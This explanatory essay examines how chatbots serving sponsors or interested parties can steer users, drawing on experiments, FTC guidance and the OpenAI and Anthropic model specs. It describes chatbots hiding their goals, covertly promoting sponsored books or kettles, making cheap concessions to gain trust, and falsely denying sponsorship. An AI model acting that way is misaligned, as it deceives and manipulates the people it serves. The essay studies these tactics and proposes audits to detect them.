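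The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, has endorsement guides that interpret a general ban on deceptive practices. They call for clear disclosure of any connection between a seller and an endorser that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. By that reasoning, a chatbot that people take for an independent adviser should disclose that a kettle maker pays for its recommendations. A shop's own assistant has less to disclose, because customers expect it to favour the shop's goods. The warning and labels in the book experiment roughly met this standard, but most people still chose a sponsored book.

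### Who would check a stated purpose

An intent card depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. The quarry company could say its assistant is there "to answer your questions about the project", which would be true but uninformative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such statements to be binding and open to audit, and Salvi and his colleagues call for independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour.

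Instructions are the easiest part to check. A regulator could demand the text, compare it with the public statement and search the logs to confirm that the chatbot was using those instructions. This would reveal an order to promote certain products or hide a goal, but not a slant the model acquired in training.

Auditors could find some hidden slants by comparing many conversations. In the book experiment, chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and 29 more even when they were told to be subtle. A single shopper would hardly notice the difference, but it was clear across hundreds of conversations. To repeat this comparison on a real service, an auditor would need to know who the sponsors are, so companies would have to keep sponsor records and hand them over. Political slant is harder to audit because there may be no list of sponsors and people disagree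 about what a neutral answer would be.

Checking individual replies is harder still. Smith and colleagues based their alerts on the chatbot's own plan, in which it noted its tactic before writing each reply. They also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. For now, alerts of this kind depend on access to the chatbot's plans, which a company that wants to manipulate its customers is unlikely to provide.

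Weak enforcement would also let people make a new mistake, which is to take a missing notice as proof that a chatbot has no agenda. Suppose half the chatbots that discuss the quarry serve an interested party. If all of these carry a notice, the resident can safely assume that a chatbot without one is disinterested. If only half of them do, then out of every 100 chatbots, 25 carry a notice, 25 serve an interested party without disclosing it, and 50 serve nobody. A resident who made the same assumption would then be wrong about a third of the chatbots without a notice.

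## How a chatbot's own conduct can show or hide its motives

The quarry resident may never see a notice, or the notice may come from the company that wants her vote. She then has only the conversation to judge the chatbot's motives by. A chatbot can tell her whom it speaks for, present the best evidence against its own case, separate facts from recommendations, admit which way it leans, and avoid arguing when she has only asked a question.

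Most of these acts also make a speaker more believable, so the quarry company has a reason to make its assistant imitate them. The resident therefore needs to know how much more often a disinterested chatbot would do them than an advocate's would. If both would do them equally often, she learns nothing about motive from them.

### Raising an objection in order to answer it

Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments as well as its own. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim that pregnant women shouldn't get the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe, while the two-sided one acknowledged common worries and then rebutted them. A label credited the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission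 or to no particular source. The table shows how strongly people then agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the vaccine is safe in pregnancy.

| Stated source | One-sided correction | Two-sided correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Overall, the two-sided version scored 5.65 and the one-sided version 5.34, a small but statistically significant difference. The gain looks largest for the chatbot, but the differences between sources could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had no comparison group without a correction and didn't ask what people had believed beforehand, so the experiment can't show how much either version changed people's minds.

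The two-sided correction included a worry and an answer to it, but no evidence against the vaccine. That was appropriate for a true claim. But the quarry company's assistant could use the same format by sympathising with people who fear dust and then explaining that water sprays deal with it. An advocate has good reason to do this, since the format seems to make messages slightly more persuasive.

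A two-sided message can also leave the opposing argument unanswered. This is riskier for an advocate, and Xu and colleagues note that advertisers who raise counterarguments may draw attention to their product's weaknesses. But leaving the argument unanswered is much more useful to the listener. Suppose the assistant shows the resident five findings against the quarry and five equally strong ones in its favour. She stays undecided, as she should, even if she trusts the assistant completely. She benefits even if she misjudges why it showed her both sides.

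Giving both sides equal space can mislead people when the evidence strongly favors one side. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two small studies by Shreya Dubey and colleagues of a chatbot that offered four mainstream and four alternative articles about climate change. Some of the articles called climate change a hoax. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other people did. Everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so the studies can't show that balance caused this trust. Dubey warns that this format can give fringe views the same weight as the scientific consensus.

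### Good manners

A chatbot can also seem fair because of how it talks. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, describes an experiment in which 1,035 Americans chatted with an AI. Most were assigned to discuss the political issue on which they held their most extreme view, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued against that view firmly and directly. Another hedged its counterarguments, acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

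Compared with the control group, both chatbots made people's views less extreme by almost the same amount (*d* = 0.27 for the receptive chatbot and 0.28 for the blunt one), so courtesy didn't make the arguments more persuasive. But people were far more willing to talk to the receptive chatbot again (*d* = 1.35), apparently because it seemed more aware of the limits of its knowledge.

Hruschka and Appel also instructed the receptive chatbot to argue against people's views, so its openness was stylistic. A company could profit from such a style even if each conversation is no more persuasive, because people who come back hear more arguments.

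In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) had a language model write counterarguments to the political views of 3,303 people in Britain and the United States. Here too, evidence, respect and a willingness to compromise improved people's impression of the speaker and the quality of their replies, but there was no sign that they changed political attitudes.

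A chatbot directly limits its influence by arguing only when asked. A resident who asks when the public meeting starts isn't expecting a case for the quarry and may not recognise one. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, users barely noticed the arguments that a chatbot slipped into everyday tasks. But a plain answer about the meeting doesn't prove that a chatbot is neutral, since the company's assistant would probably give one too.

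### Admitting a lean

A source can be biased without being dishonest, and *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* applies this distinction to automated fact-checkers. A chatbot that admits a bias may seem more honest but also more biased. Listeners discounted what the mayoral candidate with an environmentalist past said, even though they thought he was sincere.

Admitting bias may make a chatbot seem more honest without making it more persuasive. If so, the admission is better evidence of honesty, because a company that wants its chatbot to persuade users has less reason to fake it.

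A chatbot's admission of bias is useful only if it is specific. "I may be biased" is true of every chatbot and resembles the warning that gave no direction of bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which had almost no effect. If a chatbot says "My answers about rent control tend to favour tenants", the reader knows which way to correct, as with a bathroom scale that reads heavy. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* similarly treats what a source says as evidence whose weight depends on the source's bias and expertise.

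Knowing which way a chatbot leans also makes some of its later statements more informative. If a chatbot that favours tenants concludes that a particular rent cap would hurt them, the reader has good reason to take that conclusion seriously. The reader would learn less if a dishonest source changed sides, because it might say anything. However, a chatbot may not describe its own lean accurately. Since models' judgments of political bias often differ from readers', an outside measurement would be more reliable than a model's description of itself.

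Separating facts from recommendations helps less. The resident can look up whether a similar pit stayed below the dust limit on 340 days last year, but whether eighty jobs are worth 25 days above the limit depends on what she values. If the assistant blends the two, she may accept the company's priorities along with its figures. But an advocate can keep facts and recommendations apart and still choose which figures to show.

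### When candour is good evidence

A speaker's candour is good evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests or when the listener can check it. Some people already consider whether a claim serves the speaker's interests. In *Beware of vested interests*, people judged claims about chocolate milk, presented with a table of data, from an industry lobbyist, a spokesperson for public health insurance or a university scientist. Among participants who read the data correctly, only the lobbyist arguing in favour of the milk was suspected of deception.

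Suppose a shopper asks an assistant about kettles and thinks there is an even chance that a certain kettle maker sponsors it. The assistant advises her against that maker's kettle and suggests a rival's. An impartial assistant would give this advice whenever the rival's kettle suited her better, which is half the time. If a sponsored assistant would give it only 5 percent of the time, then 50 out of 100 impartial assistants and 5 out of 100 sponsored ones would give it. The chance that hers is impartial is therefore 50 / (50 + 5), or about 91 percent.

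| How often a sponsored assistant would give this advice | Chance that this assistant is impartial |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% |

A sponsored assistant is more likely to advise against its sponsor's products when doing so costs the sponsor little. The maker loses almost nothing when a shopper passes up a $20 kettle, and she may then trust the assistant's advice about the same maker's $300 coffee machine. A company could use thousands of conversations to work out which small concessions bring in enough later sales to cover their cost. If the assistant advises against the maker's $20 kettle but recommends its $60 one, it is still promoting the maker's products.

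The shopper can reasonably believe the advice about the kettle, because the maker gives up a sale if she follows it. But she shouldn't assume the assistant will be as candid about the coffee machine, where the sponsor has more to lose.

A listener can also rely on a candid statement she can check, even if the assistant gives up nothing by saying it. If the assistant links to an independent test in which the rival's kettle lasted longer, she can open the link. She can't check a statement that nobody pays for its recommendations, and a sponsored assistant told to hide its sponsor would say the same. She learns much more if the assistant admits that the kettle maker pays, because an unsponsored assistant has little reason to invent a sponsor.

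A chatbot gives the listener useful information when it names its sponsor, presents strong evidence against its own case, or says which way it leans. Phrasing things gently, or raising an objection only to rebut it, mostly just makes the chatbot look fair.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours in the first version, from May 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a different aim, to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI also counted refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. The newer wording fits better with correcting a false belief, since a chatbot can try to change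 someone's mind about the moon landings without having anything to gain.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also barred its models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience. In one example, a father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments, but no persuasion tailored to him.

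This rule probably doesn't limit most of a chatbot's influence, because tailoring added very little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. OpenAI's separate usage policies went further by prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying, a ban that probably covers an assistant the quarry company builds to win a vote.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Two of them bear directly on steering. The first, honesty and transparency, requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The second, supporting human agency, means making people better able to think, decide and act on their own. In 2025, OpenAI already wanted its models to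 help users make their own best decisions.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks the model to raise considerations a user may have overlooked but leave the decision to the user. A model could do this and still steer people by choosing which considerations to raise. A model that is truthful about what it does should not deny promoting a sponsor's kettle, but it's less clear that it has to mention the sponsor unasked.

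OpenAI's firmest promise about objectivity covers only its own products. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that OpenAI will never use system messages, the hidden instructions given to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also says that OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. The promise about system messages is one of the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. Other companies can build services on the same models, and in 2025 OpenAI said that they could override most of the Spec's guidelines. These companies still direct their own applications within OpenAI's boundaries, so a kettle maker has much more freedom to favour its own goods than OpenAI has allowed itself in ChatGPT.

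Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. The campaign chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment would do badly by that standard, since it was instructed to hide its goal.

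On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information by default and generally keep its opinions to itself. Companies that build on Claude can restrict its topics or give it a different persona, but Anthropic doesn't let them make it work against its users. A one-sided but accurate case for the quarry falls somewhere between customising Claude and making it work against users.

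### How outsiders could test these promises

OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that using the models is the only way to find out how closely they follow it.

The Spec is a convenient starting point for such tests because it pairs sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable replies. Outsiders can send a model the same requests and count how often it replies acceptably. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A model could pass them all and still slant its advice when a sponsor's interests conflict with a shopper's.

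When a chatbot's system prompt is published, as Grok's has been, outsiders can also search it for instructions to favour a product or a person. If they have access to the underlying model, they can ask it the same questions with and without a suspicious instruction and compare the answers. These tests wouldn't reveal everything, since Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions even though no known instruction told it to.

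To test whether chatbots are honest about sponsors, researchers could give a model hidden instructions to promote a product and then ask it whether anyone is paying for its recommendations. They should count refusals to answer separately from false denials, because a refusal at least leaves the shopper uncertain. They should also ask models without a sponsor, in case some falsely claim to have one. The book experiment found that shoppers failed to notice a promotion, but this doesn't show how a chatbot would answer a direct question.

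The results would show how much a shopper can learn by asking. Suppose half of all shopping assistants have a sponsor and the rest truthfully say they don't. If sponsored assistants admit it 90 percent of the time and otherwise deny it, a "no" lowers the chance that an assistant has a sponsor from 50 to 9 percent. If they admit it 10 percent of the time, a "no" lowers that chance only to 47 percent.
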